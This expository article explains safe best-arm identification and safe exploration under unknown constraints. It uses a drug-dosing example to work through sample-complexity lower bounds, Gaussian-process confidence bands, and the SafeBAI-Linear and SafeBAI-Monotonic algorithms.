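# Safe Best-Arm Identification and Safe Active Learning under Unknown Constraints

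## Finding the best option without trying an unsafe one

In safe best-arm identification, a problem in sequential statistics, a learner tries several options one at a time, gets a noisy measurement after each trial, and aims to identify the best safe option. It does not know beforehand which options are safe, and it must not try an unsafe one while finding out. In the related problem of safe active learning, the learner maps the safe region instead of identifying a single best option. Both problems arise when experiments can do damage, as in testing doses on patients or tuning robots and engines. Methods are usually judged by the number of trials they need, so it is natural to ask how many more trials a safe method needs than one that can try any option.

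*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) illustrates the problem with a dosing trial. A scientist wants to know which of several drugs works best for an illness. Higher doses work better, but each drug has a highest safe dose that the scientist does not know. The scientist knows one harmless dose of each drug, but it may be too low to do any good. Every patient must get a safe dose, including those given the drug that turns out to be worst. At the end, the scientist recommends one drug.

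### Arms, gaps and the price of an ordinary comparison

The vocabulary comes from the multi-armed bandit, a model named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each drug is an *arm*. In a trial, the scientist picks an arm $i$ and a dose $a$, then measures an effect and a harm, both with random noise. In the simplest version, both are proportional to the dose on average, with mean effect $a\theta_i$ and mean harm $a\mu_i$. A dose is safe if $a\mu_i \le h$. The scientist knows the threshold $h$ but not $\theta_i$ or $\mu_i$. The highest safe dose of drug $i$ is $h/\mu_i$, so its largest safe effect is $h\theta_i/\mu_i$. The *gap* $\Delta_i$ is the best drug's largest safe effect minus that of drug $i$.

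Suppose $h = 1$, drug A has $\theta = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, and drug B has $\theta = 3$ and $\mu = 2$. B has the larger effect at any given dose, but it is safe only up to a dose of 0.5, where its effect is 1.5. A is safe up to a dose of 1, where its effect is 2, so A is the best arm and B's gap is 0.5. A scientist who compared the two drugs at the same low dose would wrongly pick B.

In *best-arm identification* only the final recommendation counts. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, split a strategy into a rule for choosing the next trial, a rule for stopping and a rule for the recommendation. At *fixed confidence*, the scientist sets an error probability $\delta$ in advance, and the strategy must name the right arm with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the true values are. Its *sample complexity* is the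 number of trials it needs before it can stop, usually taken on average. (There is also a fixed-budget version, in which the number of trials is set in advance and the strategy tries to make the error probability small.)

Safety aside, the average of $n$ measurements with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two averages, the scientist has to push this error below $\Delta$, which takes a number of trials proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials. Requiring more confidence has a much smaller effect, because the chance of a misleading average falls exponentially as trials accumulate, so the number of trials grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. For two arms with Gaussian noise of the same known variance, Kaufmann and colleagues give the exact number of trials needed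 for small $\delta$ as $(8\sigma^2/\Delta^2)\log(1/\delta)$. If the scientist already knew the highest safe doses of A and B and tried each drug only at that dose, this would come to about 96 patients with $\sigma = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With a gap of 0.25, it would be about 380.

A cleverer choice of trials cannot get round this, and the reason is worth having because the same style of argument returns when safety comes in. Take an inferior arm and imagine a second world, identical to the first except that this arm is now slightly better than the best one. A correct strategy must give different answers in the two worlds, and only trials of that one arm can tell them apart. With Gaussian noise each such trial supplies, on average, evidence of $\Delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of results). Kaufmann and colleagues prove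 that the total must reach at least $\log(1/(2.4\delta))$. Dividing one by the other gives the minimum number of trials for that arm, and adding up the inferior arms gives the standard cost of the unconstrained problem, up to a constant:

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2} \cdot \log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, pin the constant down for Gaussian noise. The factor in front of $\log(1/\delta)$ lies between $\sum 2\sigma^2/\Delta_i^2$ and twice that, if the sum also counts the best arm, with the runner-up's gap as its own. Close competitors dominate. Three inferior drugs with gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 contribute 100, 4 and 1 to the sum. A safe learner has to pay this cost too, and in the linear dosing problem Wang and colleagues show that it pays a further amount for locating the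 safe dose limits.

The same rule applies to comparisons with a threshold. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) note in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* that deciding whether a mean lies above or below a known number takes a number of trials inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. So certifying a dose well below the safety limit takes few trials, certifying one just below it takes many, and no finite number is enough for a dose exactly at the limit.

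### What has to be safe, and when

*Safe sampling* means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial in the run satisfies the constraint. The same $\delta$ covers the whole run, whether it has ten trials or a thousand. The constraint usually applies to the average harm at a given dose, so an unlucky measurement on one patient is not a violation. *Safety by Design* (2026), on bandit problems with continuous actions, uses a stricter version that limits the realized cost of each action, so the learner must also allow for noise.

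Requiring a *safe answer* is weaker than requiring safe sampling. Only the arm that the learner finally returns has to satisfy the constraint, and the learner may try any arm along the way. Cai and Kandasamy have early drug discovery in mind, where chemists measure potency, toxicity and solubility in separate experiments. Their learner can discard a compound for being toxic or for being weak, whichever takes fewer tests. A very toxic compound is easy to rule out because its toxicity is far from the threshold, so a few measurements expose it. Under safe sampling, the learner may not take those measurements and has to infer the danger from milder trials or leave the compound untested.

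Several related problems resemble safe sampling but let the learner test unsafe options. In the "thresholding bandit" work on early clinical trials, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own, the learner looks for the highest safe dose of one drug and may test any dose at any time without penalty. Ordinary methods for finding a *level set*, the region where a function lies above a threshold, take measurements on both sides of the region's boundary.

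Other bandit problems deal with totals over the whole run. In regret minimization, the most studied bandit problem, the learner collects reward as it goes and tries to lose as little as possible overall. In another line of work, the learner has a fixed stock of some resource to use. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) explains why neither approach is suitable, using the example of a telecommunications company that wants to find the best way to share power among its base stations. The company can afford an expensive test phase, but it needs a minimum quality of service throughout, and a limit on the total would allow a disastrous hour as long as enough other hours were good. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a 2011 result of Bubeck and co-workers that strategies built to minimize regret do badly at picking the final arm when the number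 of trials is fixed.

### Why the learner needs a safe start and some structure

Suppose the learner has never tried a certain arm, and trials of the other arms carry no information about it. The arm could be safe and better than all the rest, or it could be unsafe, with the other arms behaving identically in both cases. Until the learner first tries the arm, the data have the same distribution in both cases, so the probability that the learner ever tries it is also the same. Safe sampling caps this probability at $\delta$ when the arm is unsafe, so the same cap holds when the arm is safe. In that case the learner will almost never try the best arm and has no grounds for recommending it, however many times it tries the others.

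A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can find out that an action is unsafe by trying it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), which studies sequences of decisions under a constraint that must hold at every step, counts how often a learner must execute an unsafe action to identify it as unsafe, and finds that these executions are statistically unavoidable. Safe sampling forbids them, so the learner must get its knowledge about an untried option in some other way.

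The same difficulty is greatest at the first trial, when there are no data. The learner therefore starts from a *safe seed*, an option or low dose that it already knows to be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, because the learner would not know where to begin. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use the same word for exploration that does not begin in a safe place. They add that a safe start is not enough if, for example, the safety function is discontinuous and can drop without warning between one point and the next.

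How many seeds the learner needs depends on how the options are related. In the dosing trial, data on one drug give no information about another, so Wang and colleagues require a safe starting dose for every drug. Each starting dose must also be above zero. In the proportional model a zero dose is safe, but its effect and harm are zero whatever the values of $\theta_i$ and $\mu_i$, so the learner can't estimate either parameter from it.

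The second ingredient is a structural assumption that lets the learner draw conclusions about untried options from those it has tried. Linearity is the strongest common assumption. If harm is proportional to dose and 2 mg causes a harm of 0.2, then 10 mg will cause a harm of 1. But measurement error grows in the same proportion, so an uncertainty of 0.05 at 2 mg becomes 0.25 at 10 mg. A very low seed dose therefore gives imprecise estimates of the harm from higher doses.

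Monotonicity, the assumption that harm only rises with dose, is not enough to show that a higher dose is safe. If 2 mg is safe then so is 1 mg, but 3 mg may not be. To certify higher doses, the learner also needs a limit on how fast harm can rise, which is why Wang and colleagues assume a slope of at most 1 in their monotonic model. If the harm at some dose is at least 0.3 below the threshold, every dose up to 0.3 units higher is then safe. A function with a limit $L$ on its rate of change is called *Lipschitz continuous*, and the same reasoning works even when the options have no natural order, as with the settings of a robot controller. If a measured point is safe by a margin of at least $m$, every point within distance $m/L$ of it is also safe.

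Knowing Lipschitz constants can partly make up for a weaker seed set. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) compares its own method, which needs a seed set that satisfies certain conditions, with methods in the style of Sui and colleagues, which can start from a seed set of any size. These latter methods need known Lipschitz constants, and they are not guaranteed to reach the overall best point because they can certify only the *reachable safe set*, the points they can get to from the seed by safe steps. A poor seed can therefore change which answer the learner is able to find, as well as add trials.

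### The Gaussian process and its confidence band

When the options are points in a continuous space and the learner assumes only smoothness, the usual tool is the *Gaussian process*, a probabilistic model of an unknown function $f$. In most of this work $f$ measures safety or performance, so the inequality turns round and a point $x$ is safe if $f(x) \ge h$. The model needs a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the values of $f$ at two points are correlated, typically high for near neighbours and low for distant points. After $n$ trials it gives a prediction $\mu_n(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x)$ at every point, whether or not the learner has tried it. (These are the mean and standard deviation of the model given the data; $\mu_n$ has nothing to do with the harm parameter $\mu_i$ of a drug.)

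Suppose the uncertainty is 1 everywhere before the first trial, and the learner takes one measurement at the seed with noise variance 0.01. The uncertainty drops to about 0.445 at a neighbouring point with correlation 0.9, but only to 0.995 at a distant point with correlation 0.1. Repeating the same trial forever would lower the neighbour's uncertainty only to 0.436. To learn about distant points, the learner therefore has to take measurements progressively farther from the seed, and each new point it measures must itself be safe.

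To certify safety the learner needs more than a prediction and a rough error bar. It needs a band that contains the true function with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } n\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for all" do most of the work. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that $\sigma_n(x)$ describes the uncertainty at one point at a time, whereas a safe algorithm consults the band at every point in every round. An error bar that is right 95% of the time at each point separately will very likely be wrong somewhere among thousands of points, and an algorithm that hunts for new safe territory may well go to the place where it is wrong. The factor $\beta_n$ widens the band to cover this. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*,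 prove that the guarantee holds with

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

$R$ bounds the size of the noise. $B$ bounds the norm of $f$ in the kernel's "reproducing kernel Hilbert space" (the family of functions that belongs to the kernel), which measures how complex $f$ is under that kernel. $\gamma_n$ is the most information that any $n$ trials could give about the function, and it is larger for kernels that allow rougher functions. Because $\gamma_n$ grows with $n$, $\beta_n$ never shrinks, so the band narrows only where $\sigma_n(x)$ falls faster than $\beta_n$ rises. The learner must be given $R$ and $B$ in advance. If they are too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they are too high, the band may be so wide that no point beyond the seed ever qualifies as safe.

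There are two ways to use the band to certify an untried point. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, accept a point if the lower edge of the band there, $\mu_n(x) - \beta_n\sigma_n(x)$, is at or above the threshold. Sui and colleagues instead take the lower edge at a point they have already certified, subtract $L$ times the distance to the new point, and compare the result with the threshold, so they also need to know the Lipschitz constant $L$.

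The methods differ considerably in how much structure they assume. SafeBAI-Linear assumes that effect and harm are proportional to dose within each drug, with no link between drugs, while SafeBAI-Monotonic assumes only the direction of the response and a cap on its slope. Safe-LinGapE, by Shang and colleagues, is also linear, but its arms share one set of unknown parameters, so a trial of one arm also gives information about others. BESIDE uses linear structure to reduce the number of trials. Only its final answer has to be safe, and it can work without a safe seed. SafeOpt and its relatives StageOpt and GoOSE combine a Gaussian process with a known Lipschitz constant, while Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration uses only the Gaussian process. Level-set estimation and safe active learning also rely on smoothness, though the model can take other forms. For example, *Safe Exploration for Active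 Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) uses a Gaussian-process classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones.

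## SafeBAI-Linear: choosing among drugs when effect and harm rise in proportion to dose

Proportionality is a strong assumption, but it makes it possible to calculate how much extra sampling safety requires. In the dosing problem of Wang and colleagues, a dose $a$ of drug $i$ has mean effect $a\theta_i$ and mean harm $a\mu_i$. The learner must identify the drug with the largest mean effect at a safe dose, while giving only safe doses. It need not find the best dose of that drug, which can be found afterwards by continuing to give the drug. For each drug, the learner knows a safe starting dose $a_{0,i}$ and the largest dose on offer, $M_i$, which may be unsafe.

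Their experiment supplies an instance small enough to work through by hand. It has five drugs and a threshold of $h = 1$:

| Drug | Effect slope θ | Harm slope μ | Highest safe dose | Largest safe effect | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | best |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Drugs 3 to 5 have the same effect as drug 1 at any dose and are worse only because their harm rises five times as fast.

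### What it costs not to know the dose limits

Suppose the noise has variance 1 in both measurements, and the learner gives one drug $n$ times at its limit, $a = h/\mu$. The average effect $Y$ then has mean $h\theta/\mu$, which is exactly the quantity the learner wants, and variance $1/n$. A learner that knew it was at the limit would need nothing else. This one doesn't know, so it also uses the average harm $Z$, which has mean $h$ and variance $1/n$, and estimates the largest safe effect as $hY/Z$. If the average harm comes out 1% too low, the limit looks 1% too high, and so does the best safe effect. For small errors,

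$$\frac{hY}{Z} - \frac{h\theta}{\mu} \;\approx\; \Big(Y - \frac{h\theta}{\mu}\Big) - \frac{\theta}{\mu}\,(Z - h),$$

and if the two kinds of noise are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1 + \theta^2/\mu^2}{n}.$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the effect, and the $\theta^2/\mu^2$ comes from uncertainty about the limit. The ratio $\theta/\mu$ is the drug's effect per unit of harm, so a mistake about harm leads to a mistake about effect that is $\theta/\mu$ times as large.

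To compare drug $i$ with the best drug, the learner subtracts two such estimates, so one would expect the number of trials to grow with the sum of their variances divided by $\Delta_i^2$. The lower bound has this shape. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and no caps on the dose, Wang and colleagues prove that the average number of trials is at least

$$\frac{2}{3}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1 + \theta_{*}^2/\mu_{*}^2 + \theta_i^2/\mu_i^2}{\Delta_i^2},$$

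where the star marks the best drug. In the example, drug 2 contributes $(1 + 1 + 0.36)/0.16 = 14.75$ to the sum, and drugs 3 to 5 contribute $(1 + 1 + 0.04)/0.64 \approx 3.19$ each, for a total of about 24.3. Without the two ratio terms, the sum would be about 10.9. At $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives about 34 trials with those terms and about 15 without them.

An ordinary comparison takes more than 15 trials here. For unit Gaussian noise, the standard bound of Kaufmann and colleagues has a constant of 2 where the new bound has 2/3. On the same gaps, the standard bound gives about 46 trials, more than the new bound gives for the supposedly harder problem. So the constant in the new bound must be loose, and the proof shows why.

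The proof uses the argument about imaginary worlds from the unconstrained problem. Take drug 2. It would tie with drug 1 if its effect slope were 1.5 instead of 0.9, or if its harm slope were 0.9 instead of 1.5. At drug 2's limit, either change moves one of the two averages by 0.4, so each trial supplies evidence of $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. The required total is $\log(1/0.12) \approx 2.12$, which takes about 27 trials of drug 2. Wang and colleagues treat the two changes separately, add a third world in which the harm slope is lower still, and replace the largest of the three resulting bounds by their average, which turns the 2 into 2/3. (The third world never gives the largest bound. For drugs 3 to 5 it would even need a negative harm slope, but the theorem survives without it.)

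A world that changes both slopes a little is harder to detect. If drug 2 had an effect slope and a harm slope of 1.2 each, it would also tie with drug 1, yet each average would move by only 0.2, and a trial would supply evidence of 0.04. The learner then needs about 53 trials of drug 2. The same calculation for any inferior drug gives a minimum of

$$\frac{2\,(1 + \theta_*^2/\mu_*^2)}{\Delta_i^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

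trials, or about 93 in all for the example, against 46 when the limits are known. (For the ordinary problem, Garivier and Kaufmann tighten the bound in another way, by combining the conditions from all the alternative worlds instead of choosing one for each arm.) On this sharper comparison, ignorance of the dose limits multiplies the minimum by $1 + \theta_*^2/\mu_*^2$. That is a factor of 2 here. For drugs A and B in the opening example, where the best drug has $\theta/\mu = 2$, it is a factor of 5, and nothing in the model stops it from being 50.

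### Who pays this cost

The extra terms apply even to a learner that takes no precautions, so caution does not explain them. The lower bound covers a learner that never has to certify that a dose is safe. This learner is given a list of doses it may use, which in fact runs up to each drug's true limit, and it can start with the highest dose. Wang and colleagues specify that the learner knows it may use these doses, but not that these are exactly the safe doses. If it knew that the list for drug 2 ended at 0.67 because higher doses were unsafe, it could work out the harm slope without treating a single patient, and the extra terms would vanish.

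Those terms are therefore inherent to the problem. Which drug has the largest safe effect depends on both harm and effect, so finding it requires measuring both.

Restricting the learner to safe doses also increases the number of trials it needs. A larger dose strengthens the signal while the noise stays the same, so the evidence from a trial grows with the square of the dose, and the lower bound falls by the same factor. At twice the limit, the learner needs a quarter of the trials. In the experiment, the cap was 1.5 for every drug, which is 2.25 times the limit of drug 2 and 7.5 times the limit of drugs 3 to 5. If the learner could use that cap throughout, the contribution of drug 2 would fall from 14.75 to 2.9, and the combined contribution of drugs 3 to 5 would fall from 9.6 to 0.17. The formula would then give about 4 trials instead of 34.

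No safe algorithm can avoid this eightfold difference, but its size depends entirely on how far the cap is above the limits. With no cap, a single enormous dose of each drug would be enough to identify the best one. This assumes that effects stay proportional to dose far into the toxic range, where that assumption is least plausible.

A safe learner also needs samples to reach the dose limits, because it doesn't know where they are and has to work up from the starting doses. SafeBAI-Linear is an attempt to keep the number of these samples small.

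### The algorithm, epoch by epoch

The algorithm works in epochs $\ell = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, each with a tolerance $\varepsilon = 2^{-\ell}$ that is half the previous one. At the start of an epoch, every drug still in the running has a certified safe dose $a$, which in the first epoch is simply its starting dose. The learner gives each of these drugs

$$N_\ell = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d\ell^2}{\delta}$$

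times at that dose, rounded up, where $d$ is the number of drugs at the outset and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. This is enough for the average effect and the average harm to lie within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, with high probability. Dividing by the dose gives estimates $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\mu$ of the two slopes, each within $\varepsilon/a$ of the truth.

From these the learner computes a new certified safe dose and a certified unsafe dose:

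$$a_{\text{safe}} = \frac{h}{\hat\mu + \varepsilon/a}, \qquad a_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{h}{\hat\mu - \varepsilon/a}.$$

The true limit lies between them. Early on, $\hat\mu - \varepsilon/a$ can be zero or negative, in which case the data do not yet set an upper limit and the learner uses the cap instead. If $a_{\text{safe}}$ is below the starting dose, the learner keeps the starting dose, and it never goes above the cap.

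The drug's largest safe effect must then lie between $a_{\text{safe}}(\hat\theta - \varepsilon/a)$ and $a_{\text{unsafe}}(\hat\theta + \varepsilon/a)$. The learner drops every drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound. It gives the remaining drugs at their new safe doses in the next epoch. When only one drug is left, the learner selects it as the best.

The safety of each new dose takes one line to prove. If $\hat\mu$ is within $\varepsilon/a$ of $\mu$, then $\mu \le \hat\mu + \varepsilon/a$, and so

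$$a_{\text{safe}}\,\mu \;\le\; a_{\text{safe}}\,(\hat\mu + \varepsilon/a) = h.$$

For each drug in epoch $\ell$, the chance that an average misses its target by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/(4d\ell^2)$. Because of the $\ell^2$, these bounds have a finite sum even over infinitely many epochs, and the total for both measurements and all drugs is about $0.82\,\delta$. The eliminations use the same averages, so if no average misses by more than $\varepsilon$, every dose is safe and the best drug is never dropped. Both guarantees therefore hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

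An example run on the five drugs uses the experiment's starting dose of 0.1 and cap of 1.5, with noise variance 1 and $\delta = 0.05$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every average equals its true value, though the learner still allows for the full tolerance.

| Epoch | Trials per drug | Dose of drug 1 | Dose of drug 2 | Dose of drugs 3–5 | Drugs left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
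| 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | all five |
| 2 | 259 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | all five |
| 3 | 1,137 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 4,843 | 0.76 | 0.53 | none | 1 |

After epoch 3, the learner knows that drug 1 has a safe effect of at least 0.52 and that drugs 3 to 5 can't exceed 0.48. It eliminates those three without ever having given them a dose above 0.13, two thirds of their limit, because it has no reason to find a bad drug's exact limit. After epoch 4, the lower bound for drug 1 is 0.85 and the upper bound for drug 2 is 0.74, so the run ends.

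The procedure has taken about 17,000 trials, more than half of them in the last epoch. The slow start adds no trials here. If the same procedure gave every drug at its true limit from the first epoch, without knowing that it was the limit, it would eliminate drugs after the same epochs and need the same total. This is partly luck, because at the end of epoch 2 the upper value for drugs 3 to 5 exactly ties with the lower value for drug 1. Had the tie broken the other way, starting at the limits would have saved about 3,400 trials, or a fifth. Knowing the limits would save far more. A learner that was told them would only need to compare effects, so it could drop drugs 3 to 5 after epoch 2 and drug 2 after epoch 3, and finish in about 3,800 trials.

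### Why a low start is cheap

The early epochs are short, and the learner would have to run them anyway. What matters is whether the certified dose gets close to the limit before the epochs become long. In the worst case allowed by the tolerances, $\hat\mu$ is too high by $\varepsilon/a$, and the new dose is $h/(\mu + 2\varepsilon/a)$. As long as the dose is tiny, the term $2\varepsilon/a$ swamps $\mu$, and the new dose is roughly

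$$\frac{h}{2\varepsilon}\,a = 2^{\ell-1} h\,a.$$

With $h = 1$, the dose stays the same in the first epoch, then doubles, then goes up fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold. The averages become more precise from one epoch to the next, and the higher dose compounds this gain, because an equally precise average then gives a more precise estimate of the effect or harm per unit of dose.

Suppose the starting dose is a thousandth of the limit. If every estimate is as unfavourable as the tolerances permit, the certified dose after each of the first six epochs is about 0.001, 0.002, 0.008, 0.06, 0.49 and 0.94 of the limit. A learner that never raised its dose would need a million times as many trials as one dosing at the limit, because the evidence per trial is proportional to the square of the dose.

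For drugs whose caps are all unsafe, as in the example, Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

$$\log\frac{d}{\delta}\,\sum_{i \ne i^*}\left[\frac{1 + \theta_*^2/\mu_*^2 + \theta_i^2/\mu_i^2}{\Delta_i^2} + \max\Big\{\frac{1}{h^8},\; C_h\,\xi\Big(\frac{1}{a_{0,i}\mu_i}\Big),\; C_h\,\xi\Big(\frac{1}{a_{0,*}\mu_*}\Big)\Big\}\right]$$

trials, up to constants and logarithmic factors, with $\xi(x) = 2^{4\sqrt{\log_2 x}}$ for $x \ge 2$ and $C_h$ depending only on $h$. The first fraction is the one in the lower bound. The rest is the cost of starting low, and it does not contain the gap. If the best two drugs are close, the first fraction grows without limit and the cost of the climb stays where it was. The function $\xi$ grows more slowly than any power of $x$. When the starting dose causes a thousandth of a unit of harm, $\xi$ is about 6,300, where the square would be a million.

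The upper bound for a learner that must certify every dose therefore has the same leading term as the lower bound for a learner that doesn't have to certify any. This means certification adds relatively few samples when the gaps are small. The result doesn't rule out a large fixed number of extra samples, and when the gaps are wide, gradually raising the doses may well take up most of the run.

The bounds nearly match in how the number of trials grows as the gaps shrink, but they are too far apart to help someone decide how many patients to enrol. In the five-drug example, the lower bound was 34 trials, or 93 with the sharper argument, and the run took 17,000. The explicit upper bound in the proof is about 23 million for the same drugs. This is partly because the proof always allows for at least eight epochs, which alone contribute a factor of $2^{16}$.

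The term $1/h^8$ is 100 million at a threshold of $h = 0.1$. Some dependence on $h$ is natural, because the tolerance starts at one half regardless of $h$, and knowing the average harm to within one half is useless if the threshold is 0.1. The dose is not guaranteed to increase until the tolerance falls below about $h/2$, which takes a number of trials proportional to $1/h^2$. The remaining powers come from the analysis. The proof tracks a lower bound on the certified dose that shrinks during the first epochs, and it then has to allow time for that bound to recover, although the algorithm never goes below the starting dose.

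The scientist can also get around the term simply by recording both effect and harm in multiples of $h$, which makes the threshold 1 and the noise variance $\sigma^2/h^2$. The leading term stays the same because the gaps are rescaled along with the noise, but the other term becomes proportional to $1/h^2$, apart from the slowly growing factor $\xi$. Since that term changes so much with the choice of units, it can't be a property of the dosing problem.

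A different cost arises when a cap is itself safe. If this holds for both the best drug and its rival, the best dose of each is simply its cap, and the harm slopes no longer affect the answer. The ratio terms accordingly disappear from the bound and leave $1/\Delta_i^2$. In exchange, the learner has to establish that each cap is safe, for which the bound includes a term

$$\frac{(M\mu/h)^2}{(h - M\mu)^2}$$

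for each of the two drugs. With $h = 1$ and a cap that causes a harm of 0.9, this is 81. At a harm of 0.99 it is about 9,800, and it has no ceiling as the cap approaches the limit. The learner may be able to finish before it has certified the cap, by eliminating the rival on the evidence it already has, but the stated bound leaves this out for the sake of a simpler formula.

### The comparison with Safe-LTS and SafeOpt

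Wang and colleagues ran SafeBAI-Linear on this family of instances with 5, 10 and 20 drugs and a noise variance of 0.5. Every drug after the second is a copy of drug 3. They compared it with two existing methods, Safe-LTS and SafeOpt. Safe-LTS, by Moradipari and co-workers, aims to collect as much reward as possible while respecting a linear safety constraint. It is a version of Thompson sampling, which picks options at random according to how likely they are to be best. SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process to enlarge a known safe region.

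Neither Safe-LTS nor SafeOpt has a rule for stopping once the best drug is certain, so the team added one to each. For Safe-LTS, they used a rule like SafeBAI-Linear's, computed from Safe-LTS's own confidence intervals. For SafeOpt, they divided the dose range into 50 values and ended the run once the method had reported finding all the possibly optimal safe doses and one drug's lower confidence bound exceeded every other drug's upper bound.

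All three methods found the best drug every time without using an unsafe dose. SafeBAI-Linear needed significantly fewer trials than the other two at each number of drugs. With 10 drugs, its provisional choice also improved fastest during the run, measured by the gap between that choice's certified safe effect and the best possible. The number of trials rose linearly with the number of drugs, as the lower bound suggests. Each extra copy of drug 3 adds 3.19 to the sum in that bound, raising it from 24.3 with 5 drugs to about 40 with 10 and 72 with 20.

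The team's explanation is that the other methods waste trials on finding the largest safe dose of inferior drugs. This fits the hand calculation, in which drugs 3 to 5 are eliminated at doses well below their limits. The instance also suits an elimination method unusually well, since all but two of the drugs are identical and far inferior. Eliminating drugs early would save fewer trials if they were more evenly matched. The two competing methods were also not designed for this problem, and their inventors did not choose the stopping rules used here. The absence of unsafe doses is reassuring, but each result is an average over 10 runs, which is too few to test a violation probability of a few percent.

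The simulated drugs also followed the proportional model exactly, so the experiment could not expose the weak point of the safety proof, which is its assumption that harm measured at one dose can be scaled up to predict harm at the next. In the run above, drug 1's dose rises from 0.17 to 0.40 in a single step, based only on measurements at 0.17 and below. If its harm rose gently up to 0.2 and steeply after that, those measurements would not show the steep rise, and the algorithm would give the new dose to all 1,137 patients in the epoch before using any of their results.

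## SafeBAI-Monotonic: choosing among drugs when only the direction of the dose response is known

Wang and colleagues give a second algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, to guard against harm curves that bend upwards. Its model does not assume proportionality. At dose $a$, drug $i$ has mean effect $f_i(a)$ and mean harm $g_i(a)$. Harm always rises with dose, with a slope of at most 1. (If the known cap on the slope is not 1, changing the units of dose makes it 1.) The effect lies between 0 and 1, never falls as the dose rises, and has the same cap on its slope. A dose can be any real number, including a negative one, so it is easiest to think of doses as logarithms of the amount given.

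As before, the scientist knows one safe starting dose $a_{0,i}$ of each drug. The highest safe dose $b_i$ is the one at which harm equals the threshold $h$, and the best drug is the one with the largest $f_i(b_i)$.

### Raising the dose by the remaining margin

Suppose the learner has given a drug at a safe dose $a$ often enough that the average harm $\hat g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $g(a)$. Its next dose is

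$$a_{\text{new}} = a + h - \hat g - \varepsilon.$$

Since $\hat g \ge g(a) - \varepsilon$, this step is no longer than the true remaining margin $h - g(a)$. Harm rises by no more than the dose, so

$$g(a_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; g(a) + (a_{\text{new}} - a) \;\le\; g(a) + h - g(a) \;=\; h.$$

With $h = 1$, a measured harm of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner raises the dose by 0.3. The true harm at the old dose was at most 0.7, so at the new dose it is at most 1. This bound holds even if the harm curve bends, as long as its slope stays under the cap.

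Like SafeBAI-Linear, SafeBAI-Monotonic halves its tolerance $\varepsilon$ from one epoch to the next. SafeBAI-Linear raises each dose once per epoch, but SafeBAI-Monotonic keeps raising it until the measured margin is at most $2\varepsilon$. While the margin is much larger than $\varepsilon$, more precise measurements would barely lengthen the step, so the learner needs them only once the margin has shrunk to about the size of the error. If harm rises at only a quarter of the maximum rate, each step closes less than a quarter of the margin, and the learner needs several batches of patients where one or two might have been enough.

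### Why safe trials alone cannot rule out a drug

In the proportional model, a drug's effect at low doses determines its effect at the limit. Here it doesn't. This is easiest to see if the effect's slope has no cap. Take $h = 1$ and two drugs whose harm equals their dose, so that both have their limit at dose 1. Drug 1 has an effect of 0.6 at every dose. Drug 2 behaves in one of two ways:

| | Effect of drug 2 below dose 1 | Effect of drug 2 from dose 1 upwards | Best drug |
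|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| World B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Trials below dose 1 have the same distribution of results in both worlds. A trial of drug 2 at exactly dose 1 would distinguish the two worlds and would be safe, but the learner can't confirm beforehand that it is safe. If drug 2's harm were even slightly higher than its dose, dose 1 would be unsafe, and no fixed number of trials could reliably detect every such difference. A learner that must also be safe in those cases can give dose 1 with probability at most $\delta$.

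Suppose the learner names the right drug in world A with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ it recommends drug 1 without ever having tried drug 2 at or above dose 1. This happens with the same probability in world B, where the recommendation is wrong. So for any $\delta$ below one third, no safe learner can name the right drug with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both worlds.

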